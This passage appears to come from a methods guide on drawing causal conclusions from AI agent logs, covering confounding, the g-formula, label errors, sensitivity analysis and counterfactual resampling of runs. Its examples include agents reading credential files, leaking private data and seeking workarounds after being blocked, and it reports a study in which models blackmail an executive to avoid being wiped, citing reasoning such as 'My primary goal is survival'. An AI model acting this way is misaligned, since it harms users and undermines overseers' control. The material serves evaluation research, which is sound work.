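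Han had the same problem with response length. The style training had reduced unprompted risk warnings in investment advice by about 22 points, and it had also made responses far shorter. When Han controlled for length in a regression, the estimated effect of the training changed sign. Han discarded that result because the training had affected length, and instead instructed the models to write to a set length. At 400 or 800 characters, the style-trained model was 3 to 5 points less likely than the original to include a required warning. At 100 or 200 characters, there was no clear difference. Han concludes that shortening responses is enough to reproduce most of the drop, but does not claim that the training caused the drop this way.

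Even the labels depended on the training. Han used two automatic detectors for the warnings, one strict and one loose. The strict detector also flagged 67.5% of the warnings the loose one found in the original model's text, but only 43.8% of those it found in the style-trained model's. The measured effect of the style training depends on the detector. The training cut warnings from 27.6% to 6.1% of the cases that required them according to the strict detector, and from 36.4% to 14.0% according to the loose one.

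## What existing logs can still show

Analysts often cannot repeat the runs they study. The provider may have retired the model, or the runs may have involved real users. Analysts can still remove some of the confounding by comparing runs that are alike in whatever might affect both the behaviour and the outcome. How much this removes depends on what the log recorded.

### Runs of the same task

The simplest option is to compare only runs of the same prompt. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) show in *Beyond Resolution Rates* that this can reverse a result. They analysed 9,374 runs by 19 coding agents on the same 500 software bugs. Every agent took more steps when it failed than when it succeeded, by between 14% and 112%, but hard tasks take longer and also fail more often. When they compared different agents on the same task, successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6 for failed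 runs.

That second comparison is also confounded, because a stronger agent may both persist longer and solve more bugs. Each agent attempted each task only once, so no two runs can be compared with both the agent and the task held fixed.

In *Capable but Unreliable*, Lee (2026) held the model and the task fixed, using a benchmark on which 22 models each attempted 108 tasks three times. In 515 of 2,286 model-task pairs, the model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. Lee used the Jaccard index, which ranges from 0 to 1, to score how closely the set of tools used in each run matched the set used in most of the successful runs from other model families. Within pairs, successful runs scored 0.060 higher than failed ones. Lee presents this difference as a causal effect, arguing that runs in a pair differ only through random sampling.

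But random sampling does not rule out a confounder. Like the early plan in the deployment example, an early misreading of the task could lead to both odd tools and failure, and Lee acknowledges that such an unobserved cause could explain the result. The timing suggests that failure could also cause the low score, since a run that has already gone wrong may never reach the steps that need the remaining tools. The gap was only 0.015 three-quarters of the way through the runs and 0.039 at the end, which Lee interprets as gradual drift. Lee also estimates that restarting the least typical third of runs would raise their success rate by 8.8 percentage points, but this estimate assumes the causal interpretation, and Lee leaves the experiment to later work.

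### Standardising over intent

When the prompts differ, the analyst can *standardise*, using the earlier formula for an intervention to average the harm rates with and without the behaviour over the same mix of prompts:

$$P(Y=1 \mid do(M=m)) = \sum_u P(Y=1 \mid M=m, U=u)\, P(U=u)$$

In the example of 1,000 runs where reading the credential file has no effect, half the prompts are malicious. With perfect intent labels, the standardised harm rate with a read is $0.5 \times 0.50 + 0.5 \times 0.05 = 27.5\%$. The rate without a read is the same, so the 27-point gap falls to zero.

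*Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* (Keiding and Clayton, 2014) describes how the Danish statistician Harald Westergaard used the method in 1882 to analyze 341 deaths among doctors. If the doctors had died at the same rates as men of their ages nationwide, 301 would have died, so medicine looked dangerous. When Westergaard used separate rates for Copenhagen, provincial towns and rural districts, doctors looked healthy, because the expected number rose to 392. Most doctors lived in towns, where people died younger.

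Westergaard advised splitting the data further until the results stopped changing. This is a sensible check, but it can only cover recorded variables. Standardisation assumes *conditional exchangeability*, which means that among prompts with the same intent, runs with and without the behaviour would have had the same average harm rate if they had all behaved alike. An early plan that affects both the read and the harm violates this assumption, however good the intent labels are.

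The analyst also has to choose which mix of prompts to average over. Blocking the file would affect only the 500 runs with a read, of which 80% had malicious prompts. Applying the no-read harm rates to that mix gives $0.80 \times 0.50 + 0.20 \times 0.05 = 41\%$. Those runs already have a harm rate of 41%, so blocking the file would not reduce it.

### Weighting by the probability of the behaviour

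*Inverse probability weighting* gets to the same answer by a different route. Each run counts more if its behaviour was unusual for its kind of prompt:

$$\hat{P}(Y=1 \mid do(M=m)) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i:\, M_i=m} \frac{Y_i}{P(M=m \mid U=u_i)}$$

Each of the 200 harmful malicious runs with a read counts as $1/0.8$ runs, and each of the 5 harmful benign ones counts as $1/0.2$. The total is $250 + 25 = 275$ harmful runs per 1,000, or 27.5%. For runs without a read, the total is $50/0.2 + 20/0.8$, which is also 275. Keiding and Clayton show that the two methods are algebraically the same when the analyst averages over the whole population.

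Standardisation and weighting can give different answers when there are too many confounders for a simple table and the analyst has to fit statistical models instead. Standardisation then needs a good model of harm, and weighting needs a good model of when the agent reads the file. Both still assume conditional exchangeability.

### Confounders that arise during the run

Some confounders are consequences of what the agent did earlier. Suppose an agent can check its permissions at the start of a run and again later. An early check makes the agent less likely to get blocked partway through, because it can plan a permitted route. Getting blocked makes a second check more likely, and it also makes harm more likely, because blocked agents look for workarounds.

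Suppose an agent runs one prompt 1,000 times and makes the early check in half of the runs, effectively at random. It is later blocked in 100 of the 500 runs with an early check and 300 of the 500 without one. It makes the second check in 80% of blocked runs and 20% of the others. Harm follows in 50% of blocked runs and 5% of the others, and the second check has no effect. The table shows the runs where the agent made both checks or neither.

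| Checks | Blocked? | Runs | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Yes | 80 | 40 |
| Both | No | 80 | 4 |
| Neither | Yes | 60 | 30 |
| Neither | No | 160 | 8 |

The early check prevents many of the blocks, so two simple comparisons give wrong conclusions about checking. Grouping runs by checks alone gives harm rates of 27.5% with both checks (44 of 160) and 17.3% with neither (38 of 220), which makes checking look dangerous. Comparing blocked and unblocked runs separately makes checking look irrelevant.

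*Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* gives two reasons why ordinary adjustment fails here. Holding the block fixed removes the part of the early check's effect that comes from preventing blocks. It can also create a new association, because a block is a collider if anything besides the early check also affects it.

The statistician James Robins began working on this kind of problem in 1982, according to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), and published the *g-formula* in 1986. Robins's original application was to factory workers, whose health depends on their past exposure to a hazard and also affects whether they stay in the job. For two checks $m_1$ and $m_2$, with a possible block $l$ between them, the formula is

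$$P(Y=1 \mid do(m_1, m_2)) = \sum_l P(Y=1 \mid m_1, l, m_2)\, P(l \mid m_1)$$

The last factor weights the harm rates by how often blocks occur after that early behaviour, rather than overall. The harm rate would be $0.2 \times 0.50 + 0.8 \times 0.05 = 14\%$ if the agent always checked, and $0.6 \times 0.50 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 32\%$ if it never checked. Checking therefore prevents 18 harmful runs in every 100.

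If the prompts also differed in intent, the analyst would apply the formula within each intent and then average the results. Exchangeability must hold at every decision point, meaning that, given the recorded history, nothing unrecorded can affect both the next behaviour and the harm. For runs with many steps, analysts fit a model for each stage and simulate runs from those models. *gfoRmula* (2019) describes software for this. Weighting can also handle confounders of this kind. *Causal Inference in Educational Systems* (2021) found that both approaches worked in a simulation, but warns that the g-formula is more sensitive to errors in the models.

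### When the intent labels are wrong

Requesters rarely declare malicious intent, so someone has to infer it, often with a language model. Suppose the labels in the 1,000-run example are right for 80% of malicious prompts and 80% of benign ones. In each sum below, the first number comes from truly malicious prompts and the second from truly benign ones.

| Label | Runs with a read | Harmful | Runs without a read | Harmful |
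|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 320 + 20 = 340 | 160 + 1 = 161 (47.4%) | 80 + 80 = 160 | 40 + 4 = 44 (27.5%) |
| Benign | 80 + 80 = 160 | 40 + 4 = 44 (27.5%) | 20 + 320 = 340 | 10 + 16 = 26 (7.6%) |

The gap is 19.9 points in both labelled groups, so standardising over the labels also gives 19.9. Labels that are right 80% of the time thus remove only about a quarter of the original 27-point gap, and even 95% accuracy would leave 7.2 points.

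*On the Nondifferential Misclassification of a Binary Confounder* (Ogburn and VanderWeele, 2011) proves that adjusting for an imperfect two-class label gives an answer between the unadjusted effect and the true one, under two conditions. The labelling errors must not depend on the behaviour or the outcome, and the confounder must push the outcome in the same direction with and without the behaviour. The paper also cites earlier work showing that the result fails for labels with more than two classes, where adjustment can increase the bias or reverse its direction. Adding an "ambiguous" class to "benign" and "malicious" therefore removes the guarantee.

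If the analyst knows how often the labels are wrong, it is possible to correct for the errors. Take the 205 harmful runs with a read, of which 161 have a malicious label and 44 a benign one. If $a$ of them are truly malicious and $b$ truly benign, then

$$0.8a + 0.2b = 161, \qquad 0.2a + 0.8b = 44$$

The solution is $a = 200$ and $b = 5$, the true counts. Doing the same for the other cells recovers the original table and brings the gap back to zero. But the correction is sensitive to the assumed accuracy of the labels, and an analyst who assumed 85% would get a gap of 9.7 points.

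Lee and Wood-Doughty (2024), in *Controlling for Unobserved Confounding with Large Language Model Classification*, applied this correction to hospital records to estimate whether a heart ultrasound reduces deaths among patients with sepsis. The structured data did not include smoking, so they trained a language model to infer it from clinical notes. The model was right for 86.1% of 101 test records. The corrected odds ratio was 0.89, which suggests that the ultrasound helps. The 95% interval was 0.87 to 0.90 when they allowed only for chance variation in the patient data, and 0.60 to 0.98 when they also allowed for uncertainty about the model's errors. For an agent log, this suggests that checking more labels by hand may be more useful than collecting more runs.

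The correction also assumes that the labelling errors are unrelated to the behaviour and the outcome once we know the true intent. A labeller that reads the whole run will probably violate this assumption, so it should see only the prompt. Even then, a well-disguised malicious request may fool both the labeller and the agent. *Sensitivity analysis for bias due to a misclassfied confounding variable* (2019) warns that something that would be harmless if the confounder were known exactly can become a confounder when the labels contain errors.

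### Overlap

All these methods need *overlap*, meaning that each kind of run must sometimes include the behaviour and sometimes not. If the agent opened the credential file in every malicious run, the log would contain no information about malicious runs in which it didn't. Standardisation would have an empty cell, and weighting would divide by zero.

Very little overlap also causes problems. Suppose the agent read the file in 99% of the 500 malicious runs and, as before, 20% of the benign ones. Only five malicious runs would lack a read, and they would determine half of the standardised no-read rate. One more harmful run among the five would raise that rate by 10 points. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) measures overlap by the average squared weight, which is 1 when every run counts equally. The 405 runs without a read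 would have an average squared weight of about 20.5, so they would be about as informative as 20 equally weighted runs.

Real agents can be very consistent in how they approach tasks. In Mehtiyev and Assunção's data, an agent based on Claude 3 Opus started editing code immediately on every task, while one based on Claude 4 Sonnet typically waited nine or ten steps. Across the 19 agents, those that made their first edit later tended to have higher success rates (a correlation of 0.68). But if an agent hardly varies its approach, its runs cannot show whether waiting helps or whether better models tend to wait.

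Overlap is hardest to achieve late in a run, when almost no two runs share a prefix. Two options at each of 29 steps would allow more than 500 million histories. The analyst therefore has to match runs on a summary of the history, such as whether the agent has met a permission error. A cruder summary gives more matches but leaves more differences between the matched runs.

### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

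Without assumptions about confounding, the logs in the 1,000-run example can't show whether the effect of reading is positive or negative. Filling in each run's missing potential outcome with the most extreme possible values gives a range of −36.5 to +63.5 points for the effect.

*Sensitivity analysis* asks a narrower question, which is how strong an unmeasured cause would have to be to produce the whole observed association. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, describe the cause by two ratios. One, $R_M$, is how many times more common it is in runs with the behaviour. The other, $R_Y$, is how many times more likely it makes harm. Such a cause can multiply the risk ratio by at most

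$$B = \frac{R_M R_Y}{R_M + R_Y - 1}$$

In the 1,000-run example, the observed risk ratio is $0.41/0.14 = 2.93$. If the two strengths are equal, they must both reach the *E-value*, for which *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* gives the formula:

$$RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)} = 2.93 + \sqrt{2.93 \times 1.93} \approx 5.3$$

If the two risk ratios are unequal, both must be at least 2.93 and the larger must be at least 5.3. Intent meets these conditions. Malicious prompts account for 80% of runs with a read and 20% of runs without one, a ratio of 4, and they raise the probability of harm from 5% to 50%, a ratio of 10. Then $B = 40/13 \approx 3.08$, which is enough to explain a ratio of 2.93.

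The calculation cannot show whether such a cause exists. After adjusting for the 80%-accurate labels, the harm rates are 37.4% and 17.6%, and the E-value is 3.7. The remaining gap comes entirely from intent that the labels missed. But an analyst who believed the labels had controlled for intent might doubt that another cause that strong existed and conclude that the gap was real.

Judging whether an unrecorded cause could explain away a result is less arbitrary when the analyst compares the strength that cause would need with the strength of causes recorded in the log. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael use observed variables as benchmarks in a similar way. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that this type of analysis works best for yes-or-no outcomes and risk ratios, so an analyst with a graded severity score would need a different version.

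### Adding a small experiment to a large log

Sometimes the analyst can supplement a large log with a little experimental data. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026) study this situation in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, but for a different cause, the user's choice of language model. A reader who likes concise prose may choose a model known for short summaries and also rate short summaries highly. Differences in the log's average ratings then reflect differences between readers as well as between models.

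Jin and Syrgkanis combine three sources of data:

- a large log, in which users chose the model themselves
- a small experiment that assigned models at random and recorded the ratings
- a simulator that can run any of the models on a stored input

Their theorem says that the experiment and the simulator are enough to find out how well each model would do. For an input $x$, a model $a$ and a written output $w$,

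$$E[Y \mid do(a), x] = \sum_w P_{\text{sim}}(w \mid x, a)\; E[Y \mid x, w, \text{experiment}]$$

The simulator supplies the first factor, how often the model would write each output, and the experiment supplies the second, the average rating of that output. For this to work, the simulator must reproduce the model's real behaviour, and the experiment must cover the outputs the simulator generates. Ratings must also mean the same thing in every source, and a user's unrecorded traits can affect the output only through the input. Estimating the average for a whole population also requires the experiment's inputs to be representative of that population.

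The formula does not include the log. The log's ratings of short summaries come disproportionately from readers who chose a model that writes them, so a larger log would only measure those readers' opinions more precisely. The log can still help reduce random error, because it gives the analyst a rough pattern to start from and correct with the experiment.

In a test on news summaries, Jin and Syrgkanis simulated both the users' choices and the experiment. They measured regret, the average loss in rating from recommending the wrong model. With 20 randomised ratings, regret was 0.0170 using the experiment alone and 0.0128 using the best method that drew on 2,000 log entries. With 200, the experiment alone did slightly better, at 0.0121 against 0.0128.

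The theorem does not extend to most agent runs. It covers a single output from a single input, and Jin and Syrgkanis say the assumption about users' traits generally fails over several rounds. When a user replies to an agent midway through a run, those traits affect the reply and, through it, everything the agent does next.

### Wording a claim that rests on logs alone

A claim based only on logs should be limited to the runs that happened. Any claim about what would happen if the agent behaved differently is causal and needs a stated assumption. Verbs such as "raises", "prevents" and "drives" make a claim causal, even when the writer means only a correlation. An analyst who claims to have controlled for intent should describe how they measured it and how accurate the labels were.

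For the 1,000 runs with imperfect labels, an acceptable statement would be: "Harm followed in 41% of runs where the agent opened the credential file and in 14% of the others. After we standardised over intent labels that an audit found to be 80% accurate, the gap fell from 27 points to 20. Labelling errors or an unrecorded early plan could explain the whole remaining gap, so these logs do not show that blocking the file would reduce harm."

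## Resampling a run from a chosen point

If the agent and its environment are still available, an analyst can restore a run to the moment before the behaviour, let the agent choose its next step again, and see how the run ends, as many times as the budget allows. This is *counterfactual resampling*. The continuations all share a prefix (the prompt, early plan and tool results up to that point), so the analyst doesn't have to search old logs for runs that happen to share a history.

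### Why redrawing a step works like random assignment

The prefix fixes how likely the model is to take each possible next step, and a random number then picks one. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves that this is enough to identify the effect of a step, given three assumptions. The log must contain everything the model conditions on. The random numbers must be independent of everything else, including the task's difficulty and whatever happens later in the run. The environment must be replayable, so that the same action in the same state gets the same result.

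With the prefix fixed, only the random number can make one continuation open the credential file and another leave it alone. The requester's intent may still affect harm, but it is the same in every continuation, so it can't explain why some of them contain a read. The continuations with a read and those without therefore have the same potential outcomes on average, as they would under random assignment. For any step $a$ that the model sometimes takes from the prefix $s_k$,

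$$P(Y=1 \mid s_k, do(a_k = a)) = P(Y=1 \mid s_k, a_k = a)$$

The left side is the harm rate if someone forced the agent to take step $a$. The right side, which an analyst can measure, is the harm rate among continuations in which the agent took that step without being forced.

In the ambiguous deployment request described earlier, the harm rate was 41% in runs with a read and 14% in runs without one, purely because of the agent's early plan. Suppose the analyst restores one run just after the agent has written that it will finish by any available route, when its next decision is whether to do the read. Of 200 continuations, about 160 will contain a read and 40 won't. The harm rate will be about the same in both groups, roughly 50%, because all the continuations share the same plan.

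He and colleagues point out that a complete log of what the model saw already includes everything that influenced its decisions, so the hard part is finding prefixes from which the model takes different actions when resampled. In studies of medical records, the hard part is usually arguing that the records include everything that influenced the doctors' decisions.

The estimate applies to only one prefix. To estimate the overall effect of blocking the file, the analyst would need to repeat the procedure on a random sample of the runs that contain a read, including those that ended well, and average the results.

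### Where the argument breaks down

Resampling randomises a whole piece of text, but the analyst usually wants to know about one feature of it. Suppose the analyst restores the deployment run at the prompt, before the agent has chosen a plan, and sorts the continuations by whether they contain a read. This is still post hoc stratification, even though the continuations are new. The plan varies between them, so the 41% and 14% reappear.

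The same thing can happen within a single step, since the model usually writes some reasoning and then calls a tool. If the steps that open the file also tend to include a resolution to get the job done whatever it takes, comparing them with the other steps gives the combined effect of the resolution and opening the file. Restoring the run between the reasoning and the tool call would separate the two effects, but a model that has just written that it will open the file nearly always does so. There are then almost no steps with the same reasoning in which the file stays closed to use for comparison.

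Resampling also has the overlap problem described in the previous section. A step that the model always takes will seem to have no effect, however important it is. Mahale demonstrates this with the artificial four-step run described earlier, by making the tool call always follow the retrieval. Redrawing the call then returned the same call every time, so its estimated effect was exactly zero, even though half of the outcome score depended on it. Mahale recommends reporting the *change rate*, the share of redraws that differ from the original step, next to every effect. If both are zero, the step never varied, so the analyst has not measured its effect.

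He and colleagues checked how often a coding agent's next action varies. They probed 10 points in three runs, redrawing the next action four to six times at each, and found that it varied at five of them. In one run, the action was fixed early on, variable in the middle and fixed again near the end. (Some of the other five points may have varied too. Four redraws would miss an alternative with a 20% probability about 41% of the time.)

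The remaining problems come from information missing from the log. When a run gets long, many scaffolds shorten the context by summarising or dropping old messages. If the log doesn't record the exact context the model received afterwards, the analyst can't restore the true prefix. Reasoning that a provider withholds from the log causes the same problem if it remains in the model's context. The environment can also have hidden state, such as a database that has changed since the run, or a live user whose unstated aims will shape their next reply.

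### The procedure

Suppose an agent opened a credential file at step 12 of a run and private data later leaked. To find out whether opening the file mattered in that run, an analyst would:

1. choose the step to test and decide what counts as harm, before running anything
2. restore the run to the prefix just before step 12, and verify that the restored state matches the original
3. run *placebo continuations*, which leave the original step in place and let the agent carry on from there
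4. restore the same prefix again, redraw or replace the step, and let the agent carry on
5. repeat both kinds of continuation many times
6. compare the harm rates.

One of the two main ways to restore a run is to replay its recorded results. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called SymTrace, which restarts the agents and supplies the recorded result whenever one of them calls a model or a tool. It first checks that the call matches the record in position and content, and it stops if they differ. Replaying reconstructs what the agents saw, but it doesn't repeat the effects of their tool calls, such as creating a file. Someone must therefore also reset or restore any outside state that matters.

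The alternative is to execute the recorded actions again. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) does this in a simulated environment and checks that every tool result matches the original byte for byte. Real software needs more preparation. He et al. fixed the time zone, the terminal width and the order of tool outputs, among other things, and then confirmed that 100 test actions gave identical results on every repeat. They also warn that any message used to resume the agent must be identical in all continuations, because the agent reads it and a difference would be a second intervention. For hosted models, Shah reports how often a replay reproduces the original actions rather than promising an exact copy.

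Placebo continuations are necessary because a run can end differently even if nobody changes anything. Luan and colleagues collected 536 failed runs of multi-agent systems and tried to reproduce each failure at temperature zero. Restarting the task gave the same failure in 67.97% of attempts. Replaying the recorded prefix and continuing from there raised this only to 80.78%.

Suppose the analyst of the leak runs 200 placebo continuations and 200 in which the agent takes a different step instead of opening the file. Private data leaks in 90 of the first set (45%) and 70 of the second (35%). The estimated effect of opening the file is 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.4 to 19.6. Without the placebos, the analyst might have compared the 35% with the original run, which did leak, and concluded that replacing the step prevented 65% of leaks. That comparison is misleading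 because the analyst picked the original run for its leak, which may have been partly due to chance events after step 12. The placebo continuations resample those events.

They also solve a problem that Shah identified. Redrawing an early step means redrawing all the later ones too, so an irrelevant early step can seem important because a crucial one comes after it. In a version of Mahale's artificial run that ends with a score of 1, the first step does nothing and the second, the retrieval, largely decides the outcome. Redrawing from either step lowers the expected score to 0.5. Mahale's equations also give the placebo scores, for which the step stays in place and only the later ones are redrawn. The expected placebo score is 0.5 for the first step, so that step has no effect, and 0.95 for the retrieval, so its effect is 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45.

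Small effects can be detected only with many continuations. He et al. estimated 190 step effects in a coding agent's runs, using eight continuations from each point. Only 5.3% of the effects were statistically significant, about what chance would produce, and none remained so after correction for multiple tests. They conclude that uncertainty about the outcome comes mostly from the task rather than from particular steps, though they don't claim that steps never matter. With eight continuations in each set and a yes-or-no outcome near 50%, the confidence interval for the difference between two sets extends about 49 percentage points in each direction. Reliably detecting a fall in harm from 30% to 20% takes about 290 continuations in each set.

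Some environments, such as a live customer database, can't be restored. *Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need to restore them by randomising during the original runs. When the agent proposes a tool call, for example, the software records the history so far and randomly either executes the call directly or has a reviewer check it first. Comparing the final outcomes gives the average effect of a review at that kind of point. This effect depends on what happens later, since a review helps less if a later one would have caught the same mistake. The paper therefore estimates the effect both with later reviews still randomised and with no later reviews.

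This design assumes that one run doesn't affect another, and that each option has some chance of being chosen wherever the analyst wants an estimate. It also only works for things the evaluator can switch on and off, such as a review or a hostile message. The agent's own decision to open a file doesn't count unless the evaluator overrides it.

### Five operations on a run

The table shows the five operations from Shah's *Causal Agent Replay* applied to the leak. After each one, the agent makes all its later decisions again.

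| Operation | What the analyst changes | Question about the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Resample | The step, drawn again from the same model | Did it matter what the agent happened to do at step 12? |
| Force an action | The step, replaced with a chosen one | Would the data have leaked if the agent had asked for permission? |
| Replace an observation | The result that a tool returned | Would it have leaked if the file had been empty? |
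| Edit the context | The history before the step | Would it have leaked without the urgent message at step 3? |
| Swap the model | The model, from that step onward | Would another model have leaked the data from the same position? |

Shah calls resampling the null intervention because it changes only the draw. Comparing its harm rate with that of a placebo, which keeps the original step, shows whether that step was better or worse than what the agent typically does from that position. If the original step was opening a file, and the agent opens it in 95% of redraws, the two harm rates will be almost the same even if opening the file is very dangerous.

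Forcing an action works even where the model always does the same thing. The analyst should then execute the substituted action and give the agent its actual result. He and colleagues note that inventing a plausible result would change the observation as well as the action. Executing actions is riskier outside a sandbox, and Shah's demonstrations use only mock tools.

A forced action may also be one that the model would never have taken. An edit is *on-policy* if the model could plausibly have produced the replacement from that prefix, and *off-policy* otherwise. The experiments below suggest that the result can depend on which kind of edit is used.

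### What sentences about survival do in a blackmail test

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) applies resampling to the sentences of a model's reasoning. One of its experiments shows how much the results can differ from those of grouping. A small model, Qwen3-8B, read a résumé and decided whether to interview the applicant. When its reasoning included the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no", the decision was no 99% of the time. But the sentence had a minuscule effect, because the earlier reasoning had already determined the decision. The innocuous remark that the question was whether to interview the applicant did raise the probability of a yes, by about 1 to 7.5 percentage points depending on the résumé.

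The main experiment examines whether a drive for self-preservation leads models to blackmail. In a test scenario that Anthropic published in 2025, a model works as a company's email assistant. It learns from the inbox that an executive plans to wipe the model at 5 pm and is having an affair. Some models threaten to expose the affair, and their reasoning often contains statements that suggest a self-preservation motive, such as "My primary goal is survival."

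To test this, Macar and colleagues collected 20 reasoning traces that ended in blackmail from each of four open-weight models: two Qwen models, DeepSeek-R1 and a version of Llama. They cut each trace just before each sentence and generated 100 continuations from each cut. Another model sorted the final responses into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail. Each sentence is treated as a step here because the model reads the emails and replies in a single turn.

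They measure a sentence's importance by comparing the outcomes when the redrawn sentence means something different with the outcomes when the original sentence stays. The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_j p_j \log \frac{p_j}{q_j}$$

where $p_j$ and $q_j$ are the shares of responses in category $j$ in the two cases. It is zero when the shares are identical.

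This simple version of the measure gave similar scores to every kind of sentence. One reason is that a model can repeat an idea a few lines after the analyst removes it. Macar and colleagues therefore also measured *resilience*, the number of times they had to intervene to remove an idea. After removing a sentence, they looked for the most similar sentence in the new continuation. If it was similar enough, they cut the text there and resampled, repeating this until the idea stopped coming back.

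In all four models, statements about self-preservation were the easiest to remove, lasting about one to four rounds. Their effect was a KL divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003 on a second importance measure, which counts only the continuations in which the idea never returns. For a yes-or-no outcome near 50%, that would be a shift of about two to four percentage points. Sentences that formed a plan, such as a proposal to email the executive about the affair, had larger effects.

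The weakness of the second measure is that it selects continuations by what the model wrote *after* the redrawn sentence. Suppose that a sentence has no effect, and that 50 of 100 continuations take a hard line and 50 a conciliatory one. Blackmail occurs in 40 of the hard-line continuations and 10 of the conciliatory ones, and the removed idea also returns in 40 and 10 of them, respectively. The idea never returns in the other 50 continuations, of which 10 are hard-line and 40 conciliatory. At the same rates of blackmail, we would expect about $8 + 8 = 16$ cases among these 50, or 32%. Removing the sentence would then seem to cut blackmail from 50% to 32%, even though the sentence has no effect.

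This makes the result for planning sentences hard to interpret. A continuation in which the model never again proposes blackmail is unlikely to end in blackmail, whatever effect the original sentence had. The result for self-preservation is more convincing, since the selection could have hidden a real effect only by cancelling it almost exactly in four different models. Macar and colleagues also inserted statements about self-preservation at various points in the reasoning. This method doesn't involve the selection, and the blackmail rate again hardly changed.

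The paper presents this as a null finding about what the models wrote, not proof that they have no such drive, because a model's internal processing may not match its written reasoning. The emails about the shutdown also stay in the prefix throughout, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen without the threat. Testing that would require changing the emails.

### On-policy and off-policy edits

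Macar and colleagues also tried to discourage blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns or suggested alternatives. For the off-policy versions, they wrote the sentences by hand or took them from other models or from the same model's reasoning in other traces. For the on-policy version, they drew many candidate sentences from the model at the chosen point and kept those with the intended meaning. The identification argument still applies to the on-policy version because the selection depends only on the redrawn text.

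The effects of the off-policy sentences clustered near zero. The on-policy sentences had much larger effects, and some kinds eliminated the blackmail. The off-policy sentences often didn't fit the context, and the model continued as if they weren't there. The table shows how often an inserted sentence had no visible effect on the text right after it.

| Task | Handwritten sentence ignored | On-policy sentence ignored |
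|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | 24.5% | 11.4% |
| Whistleblowing | 14.0% | 7.1% |
| Mathematics | 9.2% | 32.3% |

Mathematics shows the opposite pattern, perhaps because a correction to a calculation depends less on context. On-policy edits therefore don't always have the larger effect. Some of the difference between on-policy and handwritten edits may also come from what the sentences mean in context, not only from whether the model could have written them. For example, a handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this" is vague, while an on-policy "However, that's speculative" refers to a particular idea in the sentence before it.

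For a safety analyst, the main risk of a handwritten edit is a false negative. If a handwritten warning doesn't change an agent's behaviour, the agent may have ignored the wording, and a doubt that arose in its own reasoning might still have stopped it. On-policy edits avoid this risk but are available only where the model sometimes produces the behaviour the analyst wants to insert. If an agent never hesitates at step 12, the analyst has to write the hesitation and should report the edit as off-policy.

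### Contradicting an agent's first thought

*Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026) uses only off-policy edits to test whether an agent's stated reasoning produces its answer or merely accompanies it. An agent based on GPT-4o answers a question, and a second model rewrites the first step of its reasoning to contradict the original. The agent then continues from the rewritten step, and a judge model scores how similar the new answer is to the old one. Khanzadeh counts a nearly unchanged answer as a violation, meaning that the reasoning wasn't faithful.

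The violation rate was 92% for general knowledge, 96% for science and 20% for mathematics. Across 30 audited traces it was 76.7%. On a question about global warming, the agent had to start from the premise that humans are not responsible, but it gave nearly the same answer as before (similarity 0.97). Khanzadeh concludes that much of the written reasoning is "Reasoning Theater" and that the model's existing knowledge determines the answer.

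The results show that one false statement at the start rarely changes the answer to a factual question. But Khanzadeh also observes that agents often notice the contradiction and correct it in later steps. In those cases, the later reasoning may have saved the answer, so the results don't establish that it has no effect. Testing that would require preventing the correction from appearing, as the resilience procedure is meant to do.

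The study also reports no placebo continuations, so we don't know how much the answers vary when the first step stays the same. This matters most in mathematics, where the average similarity was only 0.671 and we can't tell how much of the difference came from the contradiction.

### Repairing failed runs

The *ReplayRCA* benchmark from Canale and Soulis uses placebos throughout. It concerns honest task failures, in which an agent tries to do what the user asked and gets it wrong. The agents, all small models, work in the simulated back office of an online retailer, where they pay compensation for late deliveries, handle product recalls and record damaged stock. In the benchmark's after-the-fact track, a second model reads the complete log of a failed run and names one step and one replacement action. The software restores the run to that step, executes the replacement and lets the original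 agent continue five times. The score is

$$\frac{\text{successes after the replacement}}{5} - \frac{\text{successes after the placebo}}{5}$$

where the placebo repeats the agent's own action at the same step. The diagnosing model can't send the agent a plan, because the software discards or shortens any free text in the replacement.

A failed run that often succeeds when repeated is no use for this purpose, so Canale and Soulis calibrated the runs first. They began with 143 candidates: 78 failures that had recurred in fresh attempts and 65 successes. They restarted each run five times at its first irreversible action, such as a refund, without changing anything. They kept a failed run if at most one of its five restarts succeeded, and a successful run if at least four did. This left 103 runs. The diagnosing models worked on the 62 that were failures.

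The best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, scored +51.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from +40 to +63. No difference between the models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. There were five failures that no model repaired. Some failures combine several independent mistakes. A single action can't correct these, and they require methods that split credit between steps.

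The placebo made a large difference for steps chosen at random. Restarting a failed run at a random step, with the agent's own action left in place, led to success 27.7% of the time. Subtracting the success rate of a second set of placebos left −0.6 points, or effectively zero. Calibration restarts of the 62 failed runs had succeeded only 3.5% of the time, but those all began at the first irreversible action. Restarting earlier gives the agent more chance to do its research properly, so a placebo has to start from the same step as the intervention.

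In one run, the result depended heavily on which step a model changed. The agent had worked out a customer's compensation but sent an incomplete email about it at step 43. Nine of the 13 models replaced that email, and the agent then succeeded in four or five of five continuations, compared with one of five for the placebo. Another model instead changed a refund at step 42. The agent then failed in all five continuations, although it had succeeded in three of the five placebo continuations from that step, so the score was −60. With only five continuations of each kind, one continuation changes the score by 20 points, so the averages over 62 runs are much more reliable than the score for any one run.

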